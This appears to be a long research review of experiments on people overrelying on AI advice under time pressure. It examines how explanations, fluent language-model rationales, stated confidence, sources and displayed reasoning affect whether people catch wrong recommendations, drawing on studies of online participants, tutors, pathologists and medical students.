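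Overreliance can also depend on how often people get advice. Participants in the random mixture saw advice first on only about a third of the aliens. Without timers, they overrelied on that advice more than people who saw it every time (p = 0.001), but with timers there was no such difference. Swaroop and colleagues think that the timers had already raised overreliance and that making advice scarce did not raise it further.

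Some people overrelied consistently. The researchers split participants in half by how much they overrelied. The half who overrelied less were more accurate than both unaided people and the AI alone, with or without timers. Under the timers, the half who overrelied more were more accurate than unaided people but not more accurate than the AI.

This comparison is partly circular, because rejecting bad advice itself raises a person's score. But a person's overreliance in the first ten minutes predicted their overreliance in the next ten, and most of the differences in accuracy remained when the researchers sorted people using only the first half of the session and scored them using only the second half.

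The researchers' questionnaires measured need for cognition, five personality traits and how people thought they performed under time pressure, but none of these significantly predicted overreliance. An aid could instead track how a person responds to its advice, but it would need cases with known answers to tell overreliance from justified agreement. Swaroop's puzzles had known answers, but a hospital might not learn whether the antibiotics were right until days later, if at all.

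Identifying overreliers could be useful because they may need a different design. On hard puzzles under time pressure, their accuracy was 55% when they saw the advice first and 70% when they had to answer before seeing it. Everyone else was about equally accurate both ways, and faster with advice first. These figures come from an exploratory analysis of the random-mixture group, which had about 46 people before it was split into overreliers and everyone else, so they are better grounds for another experiment than for designing an aid.

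Every participant who received advice in these experiments also received an explanation, so the experiments can't show whether the 18-point rise would have been larger or smaller with the recommendation alone. Swaroop and colleagues leave that question to later work.

### Time before the advice and time after it

When people answer before seeing the AI's advice, a deadline can shorten the time they have to form their own opinion or the time they have to reconsider it. In *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023) varied the two separately. Their participants solved spatial reasoning problems and estimated numbers of objects.

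According to Swaroop and colleagues' summary of the results, people usually relied on the AI less when they had less time to consider its advice. The effect of cutting the time before their first answer depended on the task, and it did not consistently increase reliance.

Time pressure can also make people use advice less. If a doctor has already decided on antibiotics and has five seconds left when the aid disagrees, the easiest thing to do is keep her answer. Cao and colleagues found that people generally did stay with their first response. Accepting the aid's recommendation is easiest when it is on the screen from the start.

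Anchoring would explain both results. Swaroop and colleagues regard an AI's recommendation as an anchor that hurried people don't adjust far enough from. When people answer before seeing the advice, their own answer can become the anchor. A deadline would then increase overreliance when the advice comes first. When people answer first, it would increase underreliance if their answer is wrong and the advice is right.

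This also means that following advice more often with extra time doesn't necessarily show overreliance. Hou and colleagues describe earlier studies in which people accepted AI suggestions less blindly when they had enough time to decide. Both findings could be true if people use the extra time to accept more of the good suggestions and fewer of the bad ones. To test this, researchers have to report how often people accept right advice and wrong advice separately.

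Johnson did so in the experiment on diagnosing invented creatures, and found a different pattern. When people took longer, they were less likely to accept advice in general. They were more likely to keep a right answer when the advice was wrong, but less likely to correct a wrong answer when the advice was right.

This doesn't contradict Cao and colleagues, because Johnson's participants chose how long to take. People tend to spend longer on advice they already doubt and to reject it more often, so doubt could explain both the extra time and the rejections. Johnson's result therefore can't show what a deadline would do. The advice in that experiment also came without explanations.

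### A deadline with and without explanations

*How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (first posted in 2024, revised in 2025) combines a deadline with different kinds of explanation. Haduong and Smith asked 302 people to judge whether 24 hotel reviews were genuine or fake. They answered alone, then saw an AI's verdict and gave a final answer.

One group saw only the AI's verdict. Another also saw highlighting on the words that had influenced it, and a third saw a written rationale of under 50 words from ChatGPT. Everyone judged some reviews without pressure, some with a bonus that shrank after each mistake, and some with a 30-second limit.

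The reviews were 45 to 120 words long. The table shows how long they take to read at four words a second, the speed assumed for the emergency doctor, with the rationale at its full 50 words.

| Length of review | Reading the review | Reading the review and rationale |
|---|---|---|
| 45 words | 11 seconds | 24 seconds |
| 80 words | 20 seconds | 33 seconds |
| 120 words | 30 seconds | 43 seconds |

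If the 30 seconds covered both answers, people would have just enough time to read the longest reviews once. They could read both a review and a full rationale only if the review had 70 words or fewer, and they would then have no time left to compare them. Highlighting adds no words to read, but people still have to work out why the AI marked certain words.

Participants used less time than they had, averaging 20 seconds with the limit and 30 seconds without it. Haduong and Smith conclude that participants had plenty of time to spare. That is true for a short review but not for a long one, because a person can read only 80 words in 20 seconds.

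Swaroop's hurried participants also left time unused, spending 41 seconds on an alien when the timer recommended 60. In both experiments, people with advice used about two-thirds of the time on the clock. In the alien task, they had a reason to save time because they were trying to treat as many patients as possible. Haduong and Smith think people in the review task were anxious about running out of time. A timer can evidently lead people to check less than they have time for, and an aid might restore some of that checking by showing clearly how much time is left.

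The next table shows how the 30-second limit changed the two reliance ratios, RAIR (errors corrected after right advice) and RSR (right answers kept after wrong advice).

| Explanation | RAIR under the deadline | RSR under the deadline | Clear statistical support |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Little change | Lower | Neither |
| Highlighted words | Lower | Lower | Neither |
| Written rationale | Lower | Lower | Both (p = 0.028 and p = 0.009) |

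Without time pressure, people who saw the written rationale had higher ratios than people who saw only the verdict, but this advantage disappeared under pressure. This is the pattern in the third row of the doctor's table, where an explanation helps only when people have time.

Under the deadline, both RAIR and RSR fell for people with the rationale, because they switched less often when the AI was right and more often when it was wrong. They had become worse at telling good advice from bad. If the deadline had simply made them accept more advice, RAIR would have risen while RSR fell.

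A simple measure of how well people tell right advice from wrong is the rate of helpful switches minus the rate of harmful ones. Suppose a person corrects 50% of their errors after right advice and abandons 25% of their right answers after wrong advice, a difference of 25 points. If a deadline changes those figures to 40% and 35%, the difference falls to five points. Someone who always ignored the advice, or always followed it, would score zero.

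One participant reported going along with the AI on the timed reviews. If most participants had done that, RAIR would have gone up. Some may still have followed all of the AI's advice while others kept their first answers, which an average might not show.

### How far the numbers support that reading

The deadline had significant effects only in the group with the written rationale. As with the high and low scorers in the meal experiment, that doesn't prove the deadline affected the groups differently. To show that an explanation alters the effect of a deadline, researchers have to test directly whether that effect differs between the groups.

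The paper's regressions don't test whether explanations changed the effect of time pressure, because they estimate the two effects separately and include no interaction term. They do support the claim that pressure made people somewhat worse at resisting bad advice. Pressure multiplied RSR by about 0.85 (interval 0.72 to 0.99) and accuracy by about 0.97 (0.95 to 0.99), while its effect on RAIR could have been zero. These estimates combine the effects of the deadline and the shrinking bonus.

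The estimate for explanations is negative for both RSR and accuracy, although Haduong and Smith report that the written rationale improved both. The estimate combines three kinds of help in one number, which depends on the order in which the researchers coded them, so its sign alone doesn't show whether explanations helped or harmed.

Two other results are odd. The paper lists identical accuracy figures for all three explanation groups, although its tests found significant differences in accuracy between them. Also, people who trusted the AI more corrected fewer of their errors when the AI was right and kept more of their right answers when the AI was wrong, which is the opposite of what trust would normally do. These oddities don't prove that the main results are wrong, but they are reasons to want a replication before relying on those results.

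The task also limited how much an explanation could help, because people who can't recognize a fake review have little use for one, however much time they have to read it. According to the listed figures, people without a deadline were right 52% of the time before they saw any advice and 55% afterwards. With the deadline, the figures were 51% and 52%, so people were close to guessing in both conditions.

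The explanations also gave people little help in checking the AI's advice. Participants looked for typing errors, odd punctuation and specific details, but the highlighting sometimes marked words such as "is" as signs of a genuine review. One written rationale for labelling a review deceptive was that it praised the hotel and mentioned no drawbacks. A reader can quickly confirm that the review fits this description, but a delighted guest might also have written it.

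Haduong and Smith suspect that highlighting meaningless words made people trust the advice less, which may be why highlighting lowered RAIR even without time pressure. Schemmer and colleagues had found that highlighting raised RAIR in a very similar task.

Each participant worked both with and without the deadline, as in Swaroop's first experiment. People who did the timed reviews early may have kept hurrying afterwards, which would make the deadline's effect look smaller than it was. And if the 24 reviews were divided equally among the three conditions, each person had only eight per condition. Someone who got half of those right at first would have at most four chances to correct an error and four to resist bad advice. They would usually have fewer, because correcting an error with the advice's help requires the advice to be right, and resisting bad advice requires it to be wrong.

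### Pressure without a deadline

The shrinking bonus gives some reason to doubt that reading time was the whole problem. It put people under pressure but let them take as long as they liked, and they spent 40% longer on their first answer and 10% longer considering the advice than they did without pressure. Yet people with the written rationale still became worse at keeping their correct answers (p = 0.016).

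Haduong and Smith suspect that the money made people more sceptical of rationales that sounded generic. Scepticism could explain why people accepted good advice less often, but it should have made them accept bad advice less often too. The researchers also discuss choking, where anxiety about an important result can make people perform worse. An anxious person may look at a rationale for longer and still take in less of it.

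An earlier version of the paper reported an experiment in which 85 people corrected more of their errors when mistakes cost them more money (p = 0.008), but payment had no consistent benefit in the later, larger experiment. Vasconcelos and colleagues had found that a bonus reduced overreliance in mazes, where people could check the advice if they tried. Extra effort helps less with reviews that people can't judge.

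The distinction matters for the doctor because an emergency brings both kinds of pressure. Another 20 seconds might let her finish the paragraph but would not make the patient's condition less serious. An experimenter could separate the two by giving one group a strict time limit with nothing at stake and another group unlimited time with a large loss for each mistake.

### What a hurried person leaves out

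Even if a deadline reliably increases overreliance, it could do so in several ways. Suppose the AI in the alien puzzle recommends vitamins because of broken bones, and a hurried person accepts the recommendation.

The person might have accepted vitamins without reading the rules. Or they might have misread the rule for vitamins, perhaps overlooking that it requires thirst as well as broken bones. They might also have read it correctly, confirmed that vitamins fit, and stopped there because the AI had mentioned them first. The answer is the same in all three cases, and Swaroop's measure counts each as overreliance.

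Someone who doesn't read the explanation may need a shorter one or a reason to look at it, while someone who misreads it needs a clearer layout. These changes wouldn't do much for the person who stopped after a successful check. That person needs to see the tranquilizers as well, for example in an explanation that compares the two best medicines.

The fall in response times from 76 seconds to 41 could mean that people skipped the rules, rushed through them or looked at fewer medicines. People without AI advice also sped up and became less accurate in the second experiment, so some of the harm from hurrying is unrelated to advice. Hurrying might still lead to overreliance, because a person who has trouble with the rules has less basis for questioning the AI's answer.

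Analyzing the AI's wrong recommendations separately from its second-best ones would help show how hurried people use its advice. If they stop as soon as they have confirmed the AI's suggestion, the timers should increase acceptance of second-best medicines but not of wrong ones, which fail the check. If they skip the rules altogether, the timers should increase acceptance of both. If they misread, acceptance of both should also increase, along with mistakes that don't match any advice. Swaroop's puzzles contain both types of bad recommendation, so researchers could make this comparison without a new task.

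The test would be stronger if it recorded what participants read. Each rule could stay hidden until a participant pointed at it, as the payoffs did in Payne and colleagues' gambles. The record would then show whether the participant looked at no rules, only the rule for vitamins, or the rules for several medicines. A participant who looked at the right rules and still chose a medicine that didn't fit probably misread them.

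None of this would show what explanations contribute unless some people received the recommendation without an explanation. Such an experiment would also need many more participants than existing experiments have had. In Swaroop's study, the groups that saw the advice first had about 46 people each, and each group's overreliance rate had a standard error of 0.04. Estimating how much an explanation changes the effect of a deadline means subtracting one difference between groups from another. This combines the uncertainty of four groups, so with groups of this size the standard error would be about 0.08.

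With groups of that size, researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting an explanation's influence only if it changed the deadline's effect by about 0.22, which is more than the whole 0.18 rise. To detect an explanation that halved the rise, they would need nearly 300 people in each of the four groups, or about 1,150 in total. Testing everyone both with and without the timers would take fewer people, but people in the first experiment kept hurrying after the timers were removed, and that would make the two conditions harder to compare.

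## Do fluent written explanations inform or persuade?

In Haduong and Smith's hotel review experiment, ChatGPT's rationales seemed to help people judge the AI's advice only when there was no deadline. A hurried reader may notice little beyond how well a rationale reads, and a language model can write a fluent rationale for any answer, even a wrong one.

In the pension experiment in *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026), two of OpenAI's models received identical information about a set of savings products. GPT-4 Turbo put more money into products with high past returns and higher risk, while GPT-4o put more into safer ones. Some participants also received a paragraph on how their recommended portfolio balanced high returns against stability. Neither paragraph would have shown a reader that the same information had also produced a different portfolio with its own justification.

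### Signs of work that take no work

When people write their own explanations, length and detail are some evidence of the effort behind them. Suppose a colleague diagnoses 80 of 100 patients correctly. He writes a detailed note for 60 of the correct diagnoses but only 5 of the 20 wrong ones, because it is hard to write in detail about a case he hasn't thought through. A diagnosis with a detailed note is then correct 92% of the time (60 of 65), and one with a brief note 57% of the time (20 of 35).

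An aid might also diagnose 80 of 100 patients correctly but write a detailed note for all of them. If the doctor trusts its notes as much as her colleague's, she will be 92% sure of every diagnosis, although each has an 80% chance of being right.

Training may make this worse. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* that developers often tune language models to people's preferences, and that people tend to prefer longer and more detailed explanations. Models may therefore learn to produce the length and detail that hurried readers take as signs of quality.

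### Neutral and persuasive explanations

Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, tested whether people follow an AI more when its explanations are written to be more persuasive. Each of their 320 participants judged 20 cases from a table of facts. Half the participants predicted whether a person's income was above a certain level, and the other half predicted whether a student would pass a course. Everyone saw a prediction from GPT-4o, which was right in about 70% of cases. A quarter of the participants saw only the prediction, and the others also saw an explanation that was neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive.

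Marusich and colleagues expected people to follow the AI more as the explanations became more persuasive. But only neutral explanations clearly made people follow it more than the prediction alone did (p = 0.03). Somewhat persuasive explanations had a similar but less certain effect, and the increase tapered off with extremely persuasive ones. The researchers suggest that people may not have found the extreme versions convincing. Those versions used exaggerated and manipulative language, so they may be poor examples of fluent advice.

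People with explanations accepted more of the AI's predictions, but accuracy did not differ significantly between the four groups. In an unplanned analysis, the researchers found that the increase in acceptance was at least as large for wrong predictions as for right ones.

This doesn't rule out a small gain in accuracy. If an AI is right 70% of the time and people accept five percentage points more of both its right and its wrong predictions, their accuracy rises by 3.5 points and falls by 1.5, a net gain of two points. A study with 80 people in each group could easily miss a gain that small, and it would come only from following a fairly good AI more often.

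People took much longer to respond after extremely persuasive explanations, although the times varied widely. The explanations were all of similar length, so the extra time was probably not just reading time. People may have been working out how much of the exaggeration to believe.

The comparison with the prediction alone understates how long explanations take, because the text appeared word by word and the timer started only when all of it was on the screen. Participants also couldn't answer before then, whereas the emergency doctor can accept a recommendation before the full explanation has appeared.

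### Length and stated confidence

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues varied the length of explanations in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025). In the second of two experiments, 179 people saw language models' answers to exam or trivia questions and estimated the chance that each answer was right. Some answers came with a long explanation (typically 64 to 115 words, depending on the model), some with a short one (24 to 34 words), and others with only a statement of how sure the model was.

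People were more confident in answers with short explanations than in answers with none, and most confident in answers with long ones. But the extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The chance that a person rated a randomly chosen right answer higher than a randomly chosen wrong one was 54% with long explanations and 57% with none, a difference that is probably due to chance. Guessing would score 50%.

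The models had information about their own uncertainty that their explanations did not convey to readers. In the first experiment, the probabilities the models assigned to their own answers scored 75% to 78% on the same measure, while people who read the models' ordinary explanations scored 59% or 60%.

Readers would probably have used those doubts, because the wording of the answers strongly affected their confidence. It was lowest when the model wrote that it was "not sure" and highest when it wrote that it was "sure". Steyvers and colleagues therefore looked only at ratings of answers whose wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. For these answers, people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, and their confidence was closer to the models' actual accuracy. Stated confidence is as easy to notice as length, and developers can make it informative.

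Even so, the matched wording did not improve people's answers to the exam questions. Most participants knew too little about the subjects to find a better answer. When their answer differed from the model's, they were right 33% of the time, while the model would have been right 39% of the time. A doctor who learns that an aid is unsure is in a better position than these participants if she has time to order another test or call a colleague.

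### Screening proposals in two and a half minutes

*The Narrative AI Advantage?* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment on written rationales in a real selection process with a time limit. The researchers worked with MIT Solve, which funds social ventures, and asked 228 evaluators to decide which of 48 health proposals should go on to the next round. Seventy-two of the evaluators had experience with MIT Solve, and the rest were students and recent graduates.

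Each evaluator worked in two of three conditions: without AI, with GPT-4's recommendation to pass or reject the proposal on each of five criteria, or with those recommendations and written rationales of around 200 words. A timer counted down 2.5 minutes for each proposal. The table shows how often the evaluators' decisions matched the AI's recommendations. The first column covers decisions made without seeing those recommendations.

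| AI's recommendation | No AI | Recommendation only | With rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| All proposals | 54% | 73% | 75% |
| Pass | 78% | 88% | 88% |
| Reject on an objective criterion | 59% | 82% | 79% |
| Reject on a subjective criterion | 24% | 44% | 56% |

The objective criteria included whether the venture had at least a prototype. The main subjective criterion was whether the proposal was good enough to be worth an outside reviewer's time. Rationales made a clear difference only to rejections on subjective criteria (p = 0.006), and they influenced experienced and inexperienced evaluators about equally.

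The rationale had more influence on judgments of whether a proposal was good enough than on judgments of whether it had a prototype, perhaps because evaluators can look for a prototype in the application but can't settle a proposal's quality that way. The rationale also had less room to increase agreement on objective rejections, because the recommendation alone had already raised it to 82%.

Evaluators may be right to be influenced by an argument about quality, so the researchers also compared their choices with outside experts' ratings. In the April 2025 version of the paper, evaluators who saw only recommendations chose better proposals than either evaluators without AI or evaluators who also saw rationales. A later version, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), reports that both forms of AI help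 improved on unaided screening, but that rationales brought no improvement over recommendations alone.

Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, quotes a newer version that is less favourable to rationales. That version concludes that bare recommendations improve decisions "whereas narrative explanations do not", and that rationales substantially increased the number of proposals that evaluators rejected but the experts wanted to advance. The versions differ on whether a recommendation with a rationale is better than no AI, but adding the rationale did not improve decisions in any of them. The experts' opinions are an imperfect standard because nobody yet knows how successful these early ventures will be.

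The evaluators took about the same time in all three conditions, so reading a rationale left them less time for the proposal. At four words a second, a 200-word rationale takes 50 seconds to read, a third of the time available. If each of the five criteria had a rationale of that length, reading them all would take more than four minutes. In that case, evaluators must have skipped or skimmed much of the text.

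However, evaluators don't seem to have ignored the rationales. In the later version, Lane and colleagues found that evaluators agreed with the AI more when its rationales were persuasive and consistent across the criteria, and suggest that they used coherence as a shortcut. This is superficial processing, but people have to read some of the text to notice that it is coherent. The result therefore doesn't fit the strongest form of the cue claim, that the mere presence of an explanation is enough.

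The researchers also recorded mouse clicks in most sessions. When the AI gave a rationale for rejecting a proposal on objective criteria, evaluators who clicked more were more likely to overrule the AI. Looking further into the proposal may have helped them find the AI's errors, but evaluators who already disagreed with the AI may also have clicked more to find evidence for their view.

### Sources and contradictions

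Kim and colleagues found two features that reduced reliance on wrong answers. They first watched 16 people use ChatGPT to answer factual and mathematical questions. The participants looked for sources and became suspicious when the AI contradicted itself. In the main experiment, 308 people answered difficult questions with help from a fictional language model called Theta. The researchers varied whether its answer was right, whether it included an explanation and whether it included links to sources.

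| Feature of the answer | Reliance on right answers | Reliance on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation | Higher | Higher |
| Links to sources | Higher, but by less than with an explanation | Lower |

Sources therefore changed reliance in the right direction in both cases. *To Believe or Not To Believe* had found a similar contrast between source passages and explanations, but there the passages did not produce this increase in reliance on the AI.

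People also relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself than when it was consistent or when they got no explanation. If the explanation the doctor reads states that the right lung is clear and, two sentences later, that a shadow in the right lung suggests pneumonia, she can tell before looking at the X-ray that one of the statements must be false.

The evidence on contradictions is weaker than the evidence on sources, because only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained one. The researchers used contradictions that the AI had produced by itself, so those three questions may have differed from the rest in other ways. But Kim and colleagues note that Si and colleagues found a similar effect in a smaller study.

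Developers can't rely on a model to contradict itself whenever it is wrong, and a model that writes more consistently will produce fewer contradictions to alert readers to its errors. An aid could instead answer the same question several times and highlight any disagreement among the answers. This would expose some errors, but not those the model repeats every time.

Sources may also be less useful to someone in a hurry. Kim and colleagues mention an earlier study in which people rarely clicked on links, and note that readers may take the presence of sources as a sign of credibility. If the doctor has 40 seconds, a link to a 20-page guideline could make her trust the aid more without giving her a practical way to check it. The aid could avoid this by showing the relevant sentence beside its recommendation.

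### Showing the reasoning steps

Language models can also display a chain of reasoning steps, which in principle lets a reader check one step at a time. But the people interviewed for *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) often found these chains too long, repetitive and badly organized. They had trouble following when the reasoning jumped ahead or went back to correct itself. Some resorted to searching the web, and one wanted a tool that would review each step and flag possible errors.

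*Critical or Compliant?* (2025) tested whether people notice flaws in a model's displayed reasoning. Participants detected fewer errors when they agreed with the model and trusted it more. This is only a correlation, and someone who misses an error has less reason to disagree. Missing steps were hard to detect, perhaps because readers assumed the model had left out something obvious. Displayed reasoning can therefore look complete while omitting its weakest assumption.

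People can also notice that something is wrong without knowing where the error is. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) measures noticing an error and locating it separately, for six ways of displaying reasoning. Participants choose the step that contains the error, then identify the type of error and its effect on the answer. If the doctor knows that the error is in the patient's temperature, she can look it up, but if she only senses that something is wrong, she has to work through the case again.

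The doctor also doesn't have time to check every step. Checking ten steps at five seconds each would take 50 seconds. If the aid could flag the two most doubtful steps, she could check those in ten seconds. But that would help only if it usually flagged the right steps, since she would probably pay less attention to the other eight.

### Asking questions or reading charts

Text is also an alternative to charts for presenting the facts behind a decision. In *Neither Replacement nor Panacea*, Figliè, Caputo and colleagues (2026) compared the two in a study of 134 industrial decision-makers. Some questioned a conversational assistant that used a language model, and the others used a dashboard of charts and tables. Everyone completed three manufacturing tasks, each requiring them to find and combine more information than the one before.

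| | Less demanding tasks | More demanding tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Workload ratings | Lower with the assistant | Assistant's advantage shrank |
| Time taken | Shorter with the assistant | Assistant's advantage shrank |
| Accuracy | No consistent difference | No consistent difference |

The assistant is convenient when a person needs one fact, because they can ask for it instead of searching several charts. When a decision depends on many facts, the assistant gives them one after another, and the person has to remember the earlier ones or scroll back. A dashboard keeps all the facts in view. The doctor might ask the assistant whether a patient is allergic to penicillin, but she would want a chart to compare three days of temperatures, oxygen levels and blood results.

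Figliè and colleagues conclude that complex decisions still benefit from charts and recommend combining the two formats. But in their experiment the assistant lost its advantage as the tasks became harder, which is weaker evidence for charts than if the dashboard had clearly done better. They measured workload with NASA-TLX, which can miss differences that reaction times reveal. Because neither group judged a recommendation with and without an explanation, the experiment can't show which format makes wrong advice easier to detect.

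### Whether text itself is the problem

Some of the harm seems to come from the mere presence of text. Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations made people more confident without making them better judges. Marusich and colleagues found that explanations increased reliance even when their tone was neutral. Reading any explanation also takes time.

But text does not seem to be the main problem, because people accepted fewer wrong answers when they were shown source passages or self-contradictory explanations, which are also text. The problem is not limited to text either, since heatmaps did not make radiologists better at overruling wrong advice.

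Most of the harm therefore probably comes from explanations that give people no quick way to find an error. This fits the proposal experiment, where rationales increased agreement only on the criteria that evaluators couldn't check against a fact in the application.

A direct test would give doctors the same recommendation with either a short or a long paragraph, and with or without the line from the patient's record that confirms or contradicts it. If the main problem is that doctors can't quickly check the advice, adding the line should reduce overreliance with either paragraph. If the main problem is the text itself, doctors should accept more wrong advice with the long paragraph than with the short one, even when the contradicting line is beside it. Running the test with and without a 40-second limit would also show whether doctors still look at the line when they are in a hurry.

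## Do professionals with real workloads behave the same way?

Most experiments so far used paid online participants, who worked on unfamiliar puzzles for a small bonus and had no other tasks. An emergency doctor's years of training should make checking the AI's advice quicker and more likely to find an error, and her patient's health is a better reason to check than a 50-cent bonus. But each second she spends on one patient keeps another waiting, and if she trusts her own judgment, she may also dismiss good advice.

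### Training and independence

Few experiments give professionals and volunteers the same task. In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) asked 47 trained tutors and 48 online volunteers to judge whether a tutor had praised a student effectively. Praising the student's effort counted as effective, while a bare "good job" did not. GPT-4 advised them, and the researchers chose the cases so that it was right on 16 of every 20. The table shows how often people answered wrongly when GPT-4 was wrong.

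| | Tutors | Volunteers |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 52% | 54% |
| Advice only | 66% | 76% |
| Advice with highlighted words | 65% | 79% |
| Advice with written reasons | 75% | 80% |
| Advice with both | 72% | 84% |

People made more than half of these mistakes without any advice. Averaged over the four kinds of help, the AI added 18 percentage points to the tutors' error rate and 26 to the volunteers'. The tutors were better at resisting bad advice, but they also overrode more of the good advice. Over the whole experiment, the tutors were right 71% of the time and the volunteers 75%. Always following the AI would have made them right 80% of the time.

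The tutors' training had not made them better at the task. Without AI, they were right 70% of the time and the volunteers 71%, perhaps because everyone had first taken a short lesson on praise. The tutors were also much younger, averaging 22 years old compared with 39 for the volunteers. Their independence may have come more from confidence in their own judgment than from skill.

Training did not clearly protect people against persuasive text. Written reasons increased overreliance across the two groups (p = 0.004) and raised the tutors' average time per judgment from about six seconds to ten. Judgments took just as long with highlighting, but it did not measurably increase overreliance. Experience had not protected the evaluators of health proposals from written rationales either.

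### Pathologists with ten seconds

The best evidence on how a deadline affects experts comes from the pathology experiment in which participants gave AI advice more weight under a time limit. Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024) first reported it in *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, and *Stuck on Suggestions* adds a fuller analysis. Of the 28 participants, 25 were pathologists, and more than half of all participants had over 15 years of experience.

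The experts estimated what percentage of the cells in a tissue image were tumour cells. Laboratories need this figure because a genetic test can miss a mutation if the sample contains too little tumour DNA. The experts judged 20 images on their own, then judged the same images two weeks later with an AI's estimate. Both times, half of the images came with a ten-second countdown. The AI was a working system that was very accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest. It always showed the cells it had detected and some typical examples, so the experiment can't measure the effect of these explanations.

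The researchers counted an estimate as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%, the threshold for one common test. In 38 of the 560 estimates made with AI (7%), an expert who had been right without the AI followed it to the wrong side. In another 29, the AI's advice corrected an expert's mistake. Experts gave up a right answer 19 times with the countdown and 19 times without it.

The 7% figure is a share of all the estimates, including those for which the AI was right. Other experiments measure overreliance as a share of wrong recommendations only, which would give a higher figure here. If the AI was on the wrong side for five of the 20 images, for example, the experts received 140 wrong recommendations, and 38 is 27% of those. However, nobody judged the images a second time without AI, so the AI may not have caused all 38 changes. An expert who wrote 26% the first time might have written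 24% two weeks later without any advice.

Equal counts don't prove that the deadline was harmless. Even if all 560 estimates were independent, the results would be compatible with a rise or fall of about four percentage points, which is more than half of the 7%. The alien-medicine study showed a clear rise in overreliance under time pressure, but with far more participants and a broader measure.

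When experts gave up a right answer, their final estimates were off by an average of 27.8 points with the countdown and 19.4 without it. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure made overreliance more severe. But each average covers only 19 cases, and the individual errors varied so widely that the 8.4-point gap could easily be chance. There is stronger evidence that experts gave advice more weight under time pressure (p = 0.017), but that result covers both good and bad advice.

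The experts still did better with the AI than without it. When they worked alone, their average error was 13.6 points without the countdown and 15.3 with it. When they had the AI's advice, it was 11.7 without the countdown and 12.2 with it. Experts were slightly more accurate with both the advice and the countdown than with neither, but they always got the advice in the second round, after they had already seen the images.

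More experienced participants gave the AI less weight. According to the model in *Stuck on Suggestions*, someone with over 15 years of experience gave it about 0.18 less weight than someone with under five. As with the tutors, this protects them against bad advice but also leads them to discount some good advice.

### Feeling less responsible

A deadline might also weaken people's sense that a decision is theirs. In *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*, Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025) asked 36 cadets and officers at the Royal Military Academy in Brussels to act as drone operators and decide whether to attack a group of enemies. In some scenarios the right choice was clear. In others, attacking would endanger civilians or infrastructure, while holding back could put allied troops at risk. Participants had either 4 or 15 seconds to decide,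 with or without an AI's recommendation, and then rated how responsible they felt on a scale from −100 to 100.

The average rating of felt responsibility was 75.2 without AI and 69.1 with it. It was 73.3 with a 15-second time limit and 70.8 with a four-second limit, and the shorter limit lowered it most in the morally difficult scenarios. These differences are statistically reliable but small on a 200-point scale. They matter because a hurried operator who feels less responsible might also check the AI's advice less.

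Salatino and colleagues predicted that the four-second limit in their drone task would increase overreliance, but they report how often people attacked, not how often they followed wrong recommendations, so we can't tell whether it did. People attacked in 96% of the scenarios that clearly called for it, 2% of those that clearly didn't and 60% of the difficult ones. They report no effect of the AI or the time limit on these choices. The participants were military personnel, but their average age was 26, and many had probably never made such a decision in real life.

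### Interruptions and long lists of medicines

Hospital staff often have to deal with several things at once. Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, simulated this with 120 Australian medical students in the last two years of their degree. Each student prescribed for nine invented patients from lists of medicines, and one medicine on every list was dangerous for that patient. The software gave no warnings, warned about the dangerous medicine, or warned about a safe one instead.

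Each warning gave details of the supposed problem and a link to a standard drug reference. The students knew that warnings were occasionally wrong and that they should always check the reference. Simple cases had three medicines and complex ones had eight. In some simple cases, another task interrupted the student, who had to find and remember three facts and calculate a dose before continuing.

| Share of students who | Simple | Simple, interrupted | Complex |
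|---|---|---|---|
| Missed the dangerous medicine, no warnings | 46% | 55% | 48% |
| Missed it, correct warnings | 8% | 8% | 9% |
| Missed it, wrong warnings | 79% | 79% | 75% |
| Left out a safe medicine because of a wrong warning | 69% | 59% | 64% |

Correct warnings prevented most of the errors, and wrong warnings caused many new ones. If the students had been overloaded, interruptions and longer lists should have increased the harm from wrong warnings, but neither did so significantly.

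This is a weaker test of the overload view than it seems. Without warnings, students missed about as many errors in simple cases as in complex ones, so the longer lists had barely made the errors harder to find. The interruption came only when a student opened the drug information, so every interrupted student had already begun to check something. The half-finished prescriptions also stayed on the screen, which made it easy to resume.

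### Too little effort or too little capacity

In the prescribing experiment, Lyell's team found that students who missed dangerous medicines had experienced less cognitive load than students who caught them. *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* (2019) reports this result and adds records of what the students looked up. Health organizations, by contrast, often attribute such mistakes to overload. A brief from AHRQ, the US agency for research on healthcare quality, links cognitive overload to task errors and to default thinking instead of conscious analysis.

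If students had missed errors because their working memory was full, those who missed them should have had a higher load than those who didn't. Their lower load suggests they had spare capacity they weren't using. The finding isn't conclusive, because a student who spots a dangerous medicine then has to decide what to do about it, which could increase the load.

The records support the explanation that students made too little effort. In cases where students opened the drug reference, they spent 34% of their time on it when the software gave no warnings, 27% when the warnings were wrong and 18% when the warnings were right. Fewer students opened the page on the dangerous medicine when the software had failed to flag it than when no software was checking for errors. They seem to have taken the lack of a warning to mean that the medicine was safe.

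Students also checked each medicine less when a case involved more medicines. They spent about 34% of their time on the reference in simple cases and 20% in complex ones. The typical simple case took 2 minutes 45 seconds and the typical complex one 5 minutes 25 seconds, so they spent roughly a minute checking in both. That is about 18 seconds per medicine in simple cases and 8 seconds in complex ones. Nobody had set a deadline, but the students behaved as though they had a fixed amount of time for checking.

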